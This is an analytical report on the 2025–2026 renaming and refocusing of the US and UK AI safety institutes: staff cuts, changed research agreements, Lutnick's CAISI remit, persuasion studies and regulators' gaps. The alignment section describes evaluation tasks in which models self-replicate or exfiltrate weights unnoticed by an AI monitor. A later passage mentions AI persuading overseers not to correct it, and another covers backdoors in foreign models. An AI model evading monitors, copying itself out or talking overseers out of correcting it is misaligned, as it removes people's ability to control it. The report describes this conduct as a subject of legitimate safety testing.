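The 78 revocations did not include Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which had put the US AISI in charge of unclassified pre-deployment testing. Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. For the time being, the institute had lost the document that covered equity and civil rights at length but still had the one requiring it to test whether models could help with weapons and hacking, so its instructions leaned further toward security before anyone had announced a new mission.

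### The director's departure and the job cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the post. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident the institute's "future is bright", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025), which added that the administration's plans for it were unclear. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had stepped down at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, so neither the US AISI nor its parent agency had a permanent head. The following week the administration left the institute's staff out of the Paris summit.

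The threat to the rest of the staff became public on 19 February, when Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, a programme that subsidises US semiconductor manufacturing. The cuts were part of a government-wide drive by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, and applied to employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year in American agencies. The US AISI was especially vulnerable because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, and Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted".

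That proved premature. The Hill cited a Bloomberg report that some employees had received verbal notice but that officials had not yet settled the scope of the cuts. On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the number first reported. According to Axios (2025), none of the 73 were technical staff, and 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. The other 31 may have included administrators at the US AISI, but the dismissals did not remove the people who test models. It is less clear how many technical staff resigned after two weeks of expecting to lose their jobs. Axios observed that people with their skills could easily find work in the private sector.

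The institute's defenders had meanwhile argued almost entirely on grounds of competition and security. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Meyer that closing it would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued that the country would lose "the eyes and ears we need" to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, called the cuts "a gift to China". None of them, in the remarks Meyer quoted, defended the institute's work on discrimination. They presumably chose the arguments most likely to persuade an administration that had just ordered agencies to remove obstacles to AI dominance.

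A former senior Commerce Department official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might not matter in the short term, and was more concerned that the government would see less of the world's most powerful models. Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Chuck Schumer, the four senators who had led the Senate's bipartisan work on AI policy in the previous Congress, declined to comment.

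Lutnick had given a better indication of the institute's future at his confirmation hearing, three weeks before the reports of mass dismissals. He praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one the United States had used in cybersecurity, in which the government sets standards and the rest of the world follows them. He would need a technical body to help write those standards, and the US AISI was the obvious candidate.

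### The new wording for research partners

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to the scientists in the US AISI's consortium. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST told members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". This wording closely follows Executive Order 14179. NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to bring. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs.

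Public documents support Wired's report about the skills. NIST's original invitation of November 2023 listed 17 areas of expertise, including all three of the terms that Wired found missing. NIST's current invitation, last updated in October 2026, lists 11. It omits those three terms, along with "trustworthy AI", red teaming, human-AI teaming and "socio-technical methodologies", and adds one new area, security vulnerabilities. It also refers to "super intelligence" where the old list had "AI", in line with the centre's second renaming in 2026. But the page dates only from December 2025, so it is not evidence that NIST made the deletions in March. It also does not contain the sentence about ideological bias, for which the evidence is still the press report.

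The deletion of red teaming is odd, because red teaming is a standard way to look for security flaws and has no obvious political associations. NIST may have counted it under testing and evaluation, which stayed on the list. The other deletions look more deliberate, since most concern how AI affects its users.

The agreement's new term, "ideological bias", was one Trump had not defined in Executive Order 14179, so a researcher who signed would have had to guess what to measure. It could mean a chatbot's political slant, or it could mean the adjustments developers make to stop a model from producing stereotypes, which some conservatives regard as an engineered social agenda. On the second interpretation, a scientist working to reduce discriminatory outputs could find that the agreement classed those adjustments as ideological bias.

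Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the older kind of bias can be measured. She and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. The model's comprehension was 9 per cent lower for the other varieties than for standard American and British English, and its replies to them were 25 per cent worse for demeaning content and 15 per cent worse for condescension. In a separate study of image generators, 16 per cent of the pictures of financial analysts included women, who hold about 44 per cent of those jobs in the United States. Smith concluded that calling such research ideological is itself an ideological stance.

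Her figures show that researchers can measure this kind of bias, but not that the research belongs in an institute set up to test frontier models. NIST could in principle have moved the work elsewhere. Instead, the new agreement, as Wired and Smith described it, directed partners to pursue a different and undefined goal.

*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April the directive had begun to reach NIST's own scientists as well as their partners. It notes that the agency had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

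It is unclear whether the new terms changed any research. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* observed that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In May 2026, NIST (2026) dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, cited Executive Order 14179 as a basis for its work, and told existing members that they might have to sign amendments reflecting its "refocused direction". Yet NIST still mentioned bias. One of the six task groups in the new structure deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools, though the group's title does not specify which kind of bias it studies.

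### What Lutnick announced

Lutnick announced the new name and purpose on 3 June, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* (2025). The full title calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI would stay inside NIST, and Lutnick gave it a general role and six tasks.

CAISI's general role was to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Much of this was already in Biden's 2024 memorandum, which made the US AISI the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Lutnick shifted the emphasis somewhat, from the government approaching companies to companies approaching the government. He also said the research would help in "harnessing" AI as well as securing it, which makes CAISI partly a service to the industry whose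 products it tests.

The first of CAISI's six tasks was to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to help industry develop voluntary standards. The department's 2023 plans had been broader, but Lutnick mentioned only security. The standards remained voluntary, consistent with what he had told senators in January.

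Lutnick said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum also included these three subjects, along with a fourth, system autonomy, which is not on Lutnick's list.

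Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but biosecurity fits his list only if the word means that testers can show a dangerous capability in an experiment, rather than that the risk has already caused harm. Testers can check whether a model could help with a biological attack before one happens. Loss of control would then qualify too, at least in part, because testers can also check for some of the abilities involved, such as deception. The words "such as" also leave room for other subjects. Lutnick therefore did not forbid work on autonomy, but he dropped it from a list that had previously included it, and an official deciding what to test first would probably have noticed the omission.

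The largest addition to the old remit is two tasks concerning foreign AI. CAISI would compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess "the state of international AI competition". Lutnick did not name China, although American officials and commentators usually mean China when they discuss AI competition. Some of this work differs from safety testing, because counting the companies that use a foreign model requires market data but no assessment of whether the model is dangerous.

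CAISI would also look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses or instructions that let someone else control or exploit a system. Finding backdoors is a technical task, but testing for foreign influence is partly about content, since a tester has to judge what a model says about politics to decide whether it repeats a government's propaganda. The administration objected to official judgements about speech, yet it was asking its own scientists to make them about adversaries' models.

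Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only when discussing adversaries' systems. An American model that misled its own users would fit better under his general promise to identify "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems developed in the United States and abroad. CAISI could therefore study this kind of risk in American models, but it had no specific instruction to do so.

CAISI would coordinate its security work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The three departments already belonged to the US AISI's TRAINS Taskforce, so this coordination mostly extended an existing arrangement. Lutnick also mentioned regular cooperation with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency.

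The last task, which has no equivalent in the US AISI's earlier remit, was for CAISI to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Lutnick did not mention cooperation with other countries' institutes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The task could also give other governments a reason to doubt CAISI's finding that an American model is safe, even if the testing was sound, because CAISI might also be opposing foreign rules for that model.

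Lutnick did not announce a budget, a permanent director or any legal power to obtain models, and he did not mention bias. NIST's leaders repeated only the least contentious parts of his announcement. On 10 June Craig Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told the agency's advisory committee that CAISI would be industry's point of contact and would remain within NIST. His slides did not mention censorship, adversaries or foreign regulation, possibly because they were brief. Burkhardt was only the acting director of NIST, five months after Locascio had left.

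### Censorship "under the guise of national security"

Lutnick gave one reason for the change, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for too long. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence he promised that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025), who writes on AI policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick was promising both to free companies from national security standards and to hold them to those standards.

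Lutnick's complaint does not fit the US AISI very well, because the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. The best candidate for regulation in the name of security is the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, but Trump had already abolished that duty in January, so renaming the institute in June could not correct it. Lutnick gave no example of censorship, and what he meant by it is even less clear. He may have been thinking of Biden's inclusion of discriminatory outputs among the flaws that red teams should look for, or of his administration's wider concern with disinformation.

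The two sentences can be consistent on a charitable reading. Lutnick may have thought that Biden's officials had stretched "national security" to cover matters that had little to do with it, and wanted to confine the phrase to threats such as chemical weapons and cyber attacks. "Demonstrable" would then be the important word, because it would stop officials from justifying new rules with speculative dangers. This position is coherent, and many supporters of security testing hold something like it.

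Lutnick also used the term "national security" broadly. He assigned a centre with a national security mission to monitor international competition and oppose foreign regulation, both of which are largely commercial tasks. If national security should not be a cover for regulation, it is not obvious why it should be one for trade policy. He seems to have objected less to the breadth of the idea than to its use in placing obligations on American companies.

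### How the British and American texts differ

The two governments had reached similar positions on weapons and cyber attacks through different arguments. In Munich, Kyle had presented security as a condition of economic growth. Lutnick believed that government standards had been holding innovators back, and treated national security as the one limit he would keep.

| Subject | UK texts, February 2025 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
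|---|---|---|
| Reason given | The new name fits the institute's focus on serious security risks | Officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation |
| Cyber, chemical and biological threats | Yes | Yes |
| Crime | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Bias and speech | Not a focus | Bias not mentioned; censorship condemned |
| Loss of control | Yes, in Kyle's speech; risks from AI systems themselves in two other texts | Not mentioned by name |
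| Foreign models | Test models "wherever they come from" | Assess adversaries' models for capability, backdoors and influence |
| International competition | Growth and an AI cluster in Britain | Assess the competition and ensure US dominance of standards |
| Role toward industry | Testing is no barrier to market access | Industry's primary point of contact |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guard against it when it burdens US technology |

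Kyle's criminal misuse team has no American counterpart. Lutnick defined the threats to be tested entirely in terms of national security. Fraud probably harms more people in an ordinary year than any of the attacks Lutnick listed, but police and regulators mostly handle it, and preventing it does little to help a country compete with China.

Lutnick and Kyle differed over industry partly because of where the companies are. Most leading frontier developers are American, so Lutnick could present their success abroad as a national interest. Kyle was trying to attract the same companies to Britain, and he had no comparable group of British developers to defend from foreign rules. He also had less to lose by drawing attention to loss of control, though this does not explain why he discussed it at such length.

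### Continuity or a change of priorities

Carson, who had warned in February that the cuts would be a gift to China, welcomed the June announcement. In MacKenzie's ARI press release, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He credited this to support from both parties, industry and the public. He saw CAISI's interest in security vulnerabilities and in both domestic and foreign models as a sign that the administration understood the need for both innovation and security. ARI also noted that Trump's budget for the coming year proposed maintaining funding for AI research.

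This view explains why CAISI stayed in NIST, kept seeking voluntary agreements and focused on the same threats that the US AISI had put first in its testing plans under Biden. If the administration had simply wanted to get rid of the institute, it could have let the February cuts go ahead or closed it in June. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the new name would not mean abandoning safety concerns.

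But Carson could call the core mission unchanged only because he defined it as model evaluation and security. His account omits the deletions from the partner agreements, the disappearance of autonomy from the list of risks, and the duty to oppose foreign regulation, which was not part of the institute's core mission in 2024. ARI wanted Congress to fund the centre, and its case would not have been helped by telling Republicans that Lutnick had broken with the past or Democrats that he had abandoned their priorities. Carson may still have been right about the testing, but he had a reason to stress what had survived.

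On 4 June Carvao thought Lutnick had confirmed the government's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". But on 3 July he wrote that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities". He saw AI governance shifting from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". In June the trade news site Broadband Breakfast had similarly described a turn toward national security and deregulation, and had connected the announcement with a proposed ten-year moratorium on new state AI laws.

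Carvao can explain the parts of the record that Carson passes over. The tasks on competition, standards and foreign rules fit his description, as does the March agreement's emphasis on economic competitiveness. He is less convincing on what the change replaced. The US AISI never had much power to hold companies accountable to the public, and its first planned tests were for national security threats rather than the whole range of long-term risks. "Above all" is also too strong, because the statement calls for the government to keep testing American models for help with biological and chemical weapons, which a government that cared only about speed would not do.

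The two accounts are compatible. Lutnick preserved most of the security testing, as Carson says, but changed what the government wanted the results for, as Carvao says. In 2024 the US AISI planned to give companies feedback so that they could make their models safer. CAISI would still work with companies on security, but it would also measure the United States' lead over its adversaries and argue against other countries' rules.

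Carson added that lawmakers now had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". These matter more than the name, because Lutnick had given the centre more duties without announcing new staff or money, and a small team with more to do would have to choose which work to postpone.

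## What was dropped, what was kept and who took up the rest

Kyle and Lutnick both described in 2025 what their institutes would work on, but neither listed the projects that would stop. The institutes' later publications show a more uneven change than the announcements suggested. The UK AISI's remit no longer covered bias, but the institute continued to study persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and loss of control, partly under new headings. In the United States, NIST reportedly cut discrimination and synthetic content from its agreement with outside researchers, but by August 2026 it had not finished a rewrite of its main AI guidance that the White House had ordered a year earlier. In both countries, the questions the institutes set aside are now mostly left to regulators, who seldom see a model before its release.

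### The new British headings

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written under the new name, replaces the founding paper's four areas for testing with six "risk domains". Cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems continue subjects from the tests published in May 2024. Kyle added criminal misuse in Munich. The other two, societal resilience and human influence, cover much of what used to come under societal impacts. Societal resilience concerns risks that emerge as frontier AI becomes widely used and interacts with economic and social structures. Human influence concerns the use of AI to manipulate, persuade, deceive or "imperceptibly influence" people.

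None of the six is named for bias, discrimination or privacy. A researcher could fit discrimination under societal resilience, since job markets and benefits systems are social structures, but would have to reconcile this with the exclusion Kyle's department announced in February 2025.

The institute describes its test for choosing subjects in two slightly different ways. In one place it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security, and in another it replaces "or" with "and". The difference matters for bias, because discrimination by a system that screens millions of job applications could count as severe and widespread harm, but hardly anyone would call it a threat to national security. It could therefore pass the first version of the test but would fail the second.

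The institute also prefers to work on risks that the most advanced AI in particular makes worse. This would have been a better argument for leaving bias to others than the one Kyle gave, because many of the best-documented cases of bias involve older, narrower systems such as facial recognition. The argument is still incomplete, since chatbots can discriminate too.

The institute also says its work is too sensitive to allow it to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, so it may study subjects that are not on its agenda. But secrecy is much more likely to explain a gap in the weapons research than a missing programme on bias.

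### Bias and discrimination

The UK AISI had begun work on bias before the renaming. In February 2024 it published its approach to evaluations and initial findings, including a case study on bias in large language models. It had also invited the grant applications that Meyer described. The tests it published in May 2024 did not cover bias, so Kyle seems to have ended an early line of research rather than a regular part of the institute's model testing. This was still a loss, because the institute had both early access to frontier models and staff hired to study their social effects, which few other bodies could have combined.

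The American institute's earlier agreement with its research partners encouraged them to help identify and fix discriminatory behaviour related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality, according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, apparently a repost of Wired's report of March 2025. NIST removed that encouragement, although one of the renamed consortium's task groups still has "bias" in its title.

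### The order to rewrite NIST's framework

The American instruction with the widest potential reach concerns NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST wrote it over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organisations. The framework includes fairness in its definition of trustworthy AI. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises this part of the definition as saying that AI should be "fair, with managed harmful bias".

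In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST reports this instruction in the framework's online edition and says there that it is updating the text. On 21 August 2026, more than a year later, the framework's entry page still described the revised version as "in progress".

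While the deletions were still pending, NIST was extending the framework toward a security subject. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. A profile is a supplement that applies the framework to one sector. NIST announced the note on another page titled *AI Risk Management Framework*, next to a notice that it is revising version 1.0.

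Until NIST issues the revision, organisations that follow the framework are still working from the 2023 text. It is unclear how much the revision would remove. The White House named diversity, equity and inclusion but not bias, so NIST could delete references to the first three and still tell companies to manage harmful bias, or it could decide that the topics belong together and delete them all. The instruction may already have had some effect, because a company designing its procedures in 2026 has little reason to build them around passages that NIST has orders to remove, but this is a guess.

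### Speech, misinformation and synthetic content

The UK AISI's founding paper covered misinformation, in the form of disinformation campaigns, but not freedom of speech, so the institute had no research on freedom of speech to end. It now has no domain called misinformation, but its researchers still measure false claims as part of their work on persuasion. In the study later published in *Science*, they checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that AI models made while arguing about British politics.

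This work is consistent with the institute's position that it does not look into speech, if "speech" means what citizens may say, because the researchers were checking statements that models produced on their instructions. But scoring a claim about immigration or taxes as inaccurate is still a judgement on a political subject. Kyle's department evidently accepted that government scientists could make such judgements competently, which further weakens his argument that they should leave bias to politicians.

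Under Biden, the US AISI's tasks included standards for authenticating synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video) and guidance on detecting it. According to the Wired repost, the new partner agreement of March 2025 no longer mentioned tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance", or the labelling of synthetic content. In June, Lutnick left synthetic content out of CAISI's six tasks.

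The repost is a weak source on its own, but its account fits the deletions from NIST's public list of skills and the emphasis of Lutnick's statement. This evidence doesn't establish that NIST ended the work, because NIST can drop a task from its agreement with outside partners and still have its own staff work on it.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team now covers faked voices and images. The institute plans to extend the team's evaluations from text to audio, images and video, for example to test whether a model will help a fraudster impersonate someone. It is also exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The same technology can be used to fake a politician's speech, but this work would help voters only if the fake were also part of a crime.

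### Persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest case of societal research that continued after the renaming. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The last experiment used a version of GPT-4o from 27 March 2025, so part of the research took place after Kyle's announcement. Summerfield, hired to lead the institute's work on societal impacts, was one of the paper's two senior authors. The AI Security Institute features the study on its home page and notes that it was published in *Science*.

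The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the participants' ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The experiments tested what makes a model persuasive. The later training that developers give a model could matter more than its size or its ability to tailor an argument to the individual, though many people had expected one of those to matter most. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasive effect by about three percentage points. By comparison, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, and information about the participant added less than half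 a point.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. But where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

The researchers took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political group or a foreign government could do something similar without a frontier developer's help. This is a problem for any institute that concentrates on testing the largest models before release, because those tests would not reveal such a system.

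*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The table shows the changes in political opinion, measured against a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Change in opinion produced by the humans | AI's lead over them |
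|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice, three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues, about eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
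| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

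The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. Without that limit, it wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limit also reduced the number of factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think the quantity of information explains most of the AI's advantage, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect across their groups. Because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, the result shows that the volume of text matters but not why.

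In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants in the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. Unlike most voters, the participants had also chosen to take part in paid studies and talk at length with a stranger. A single conversation with an AI model is therefore unlikely to change an election, although regular conversations might have a larger effect.

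The institute could keep this work because persuasion also has hostile uses. Hackenburg and colleagues mention covert influence operations, scams, and AI systems that persuade their human overseers not to correct them, all of which fit the work of a security institute. They also discuss whether persuasive AI would give more power to large companies and political campaigns, a societal question that arises even without a hostile actor, so the new heading did little to narrow this research.

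### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The British founding paper listed psychological impacts among the societal effects to study. The UK AISI also kept this subject after its renaming, although not as a separate domain. It has since studied a recent example, emotional reliance, in which someone comes to depend on a chatbot for comfort or company.

The persuasion experiments suggest why a government might want to know more about people's relationships with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues had strangers talk for about 15 minutes, and note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. They also think AI's real-world influence may depend on how often people talk to it. The experiments did not test people who confide in the same chatbot every evening, who have an existing relationship with it and talk to it often.

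The law on chatbots has changed more visibly than the research. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful online content. The act covers services where users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, so it might not cover a chatbot that only talks to its user and does not search the web. The government asked Parliament for powers to close this gap, and in May a minister told MPs that it now had them under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to a transcript on the website Westminster Brief. These powers deal with harmful content, so the regulator may still be unable to act against a chatbot that encourages dependence without producing anything illegal.

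### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, and its failure is one way people might lose control of them. The tests that the UK AISI published in May 2024 already covered autonomous systems, which became one of the institute's most detailed areas of work under its new name. The autonomous systems team studies whether models can get around the measures people use to control them, and whether they tend to try.

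The team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to work out how control could fail. It divides each dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds a test for each. One set of 50 tasks tests self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while completing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing.

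The institute also lists alignment and control among the solutions it is advancing, and it funds outside research through its Alignment Project. Narayan told the committee that Britain had committed to an alignment fund "with partner countries", but did not say how much money was in it. The institute's remit included this kind of research from the start.

The UK institute did not play down the danger of losing control of AI after it dropped "safety" from its name. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a peer in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 quoted the institute's warning that the worst case could be "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The US position is less certain because Lutnick left system autonomy off his list of risks to test.

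### The regulators who hold the dropped questions

The British government says existing regulators deal with bias and misinformation. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities related to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none deals only with AI. Three of the most relevant gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

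The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the law against discrimination in Great Britain. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that the EHRC can demand the data behind a system that appears to discriminate, and that it lacks capacity more than powers. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35 per cent cut over the last ten years.

She gave two examples of what the commission deals with. A Home Office study of the facial recognition software used with the police national database had found false matches for black women in up to 9.9 per cent of cases. The commission had also supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the app's facial recognition did not recognise him. He could not have afforded the court case alone. In both examples, the faulty system had been used on people before anyone could challenge it.

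The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates the use of personal data throughout the economy, including in the training of AI models. It has published guidance on bias and is gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, pointed out that data protection law requires organisations to collect as little personal data as they can, but that less data can make a model more biased. The ICO also takes on most of the questions about privacy, which the UK AISI had on its list in 2023 but now has no named domain for.

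Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but its powers over misinformation are narrow. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said it can act on false content that amounts to a crime, such as foreign interference in British democracy. Parliament deliberately excluded content that is legal but harmful to adults from Ofcom's powers, and Breeze did not know of any other UK organisation that regulates it. The government's general answer is therefore wrong in at least this case, because no regulator covers legal misinformation.

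Baroness Chakrabarti asked the three witnesses whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson and Malcolm said they could not, although the ICO requires organisations to consult it about some high-risk uses of data. Breeze had already told the committee that Ofcom's powers apply to the deployment and use of AI in the industries it regulates.

Narayan defended this arrangement to the same committee three weeks later. Regulators enforce the law after a product is in use, while the UK AISI studies models before release and talks to regulators such as Ofcom about them. A minister told the Lords in January that the institute's findings would inform the work of existing regulators. This division of labour is sensible for cyber attacks, where the institute has findings to share, but it works poorly for bias. The institute does not focus on bias, so it will have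 little to tell the EHRC about it, and the commission will have to learn of the problem from people already harmed.

No single American agency took over all the dropped questions. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about an AI product, and the states can apply their own consumer protection and discrimination laws. These powers mainly apply once a product is on sale, and they do not provide a programme for testing frontier models. A moratorium proposed in 2025 would also have limited new state AI laws.

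### The committee's report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions on 14 September 2026. According to its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the committee found that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. It also noted that developers deal with the UK AISI voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. British law therefore puts most of the responsibility on organisations that use AI rather than on those that design it.

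The committee wanted an AI Bill and a single independent oversight body with power to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval in advance. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the committee's three main concerns as discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. The committee's report also dealt with systems that escape human control, and cited a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The committee thus addressed discrimination and loss of control together, as the government had in 2023.

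Some of the evidence pointed the other way. The ICO had told the committee that the difficulties AI poses for privacy could be overcome under existing law, and Stephenson had wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that a single body covering every sector might lack specialist knowledge, since AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a law firm. More money would help the EHRC pursue discrimination cases, but it would not give the commission access to models before release, and on that point the committee's argument is hard to answer.

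The government has not taken up the proposal. Narayan had said in February that he saw no reason to change the institute's design, because its access to unreleased models was already unmatched. The government was due to reply to the report by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam and colleagues. It made no commitments by that deadline, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, a campaign group that had given evidence to the inquiry and wants the government to act.

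The table groups the subjects by what happened to them.

| What happened | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documented ending | Bias in the UK AISI's remit | Case study published in February 2024; exclusion announced in February 2025; no domain named for it in the new agenda |
| Documented ending | Discrimination in the US partner agreement | Press reports of March 2025, supported by deletions from NIST's list of skills; a new task group covers "bias" of an unspecified kind |
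| Documented ending | Synthetic content in the US partner agreement | Repost of a press report; NIST's own staff may have continued |
| Ending ordered but unfinished in August 2026 | Misinformation, diversity and climate in NIST's framework | White House instruction of July 2025; revision "in progress" |
| New label | Persuasion, UK | Two large studies; now under human influence |
| New label | Misinformation, UK | Accuracy checks within the persuasion research |
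| New label | Emotional reliance, UK | Formerly part of psychological impacts; studied under the new name |
| Continued | Alignment and loss of control, UK | Autonomous systems team and Alignment Project |
| Nothing to end | Freedom of speech, UK | Not in the founding paper of 2023 |
| No stated decision | Privacy, UK | On the 2023 list; no named domain now, and no mention in Kyle's exclusion |
| No stated decision | System autonomy, US | On Biden's list of tests; missing from Lutnick's without explanation |

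## What the US centre tested after June 2025

Since June 2025, every AI model that was the main subject of a published CAISI evaluation has come from a Chinese developer. CAISI also tests American models, but the public mostly sees those results in comparisons with Chinese models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly explains this, because in it the White House asked CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, but to test for national security risks in partnership with developers.

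### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made his general instructions more specific. One recommendation, quoted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* by the American law firm Steptoe, was that CAISI should study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Steptoe adds that CAISI's findings might eventually lead to new regulations.

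Other tasks had less to do with China. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to help bring AI into the standards and methods of cyber incident response teams. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, describes a planned "evaluations ecosystem", with guidelines to help federal agencies test the AI they use. The order to revise the AI Risk Management Framework went to NIST as a whole.

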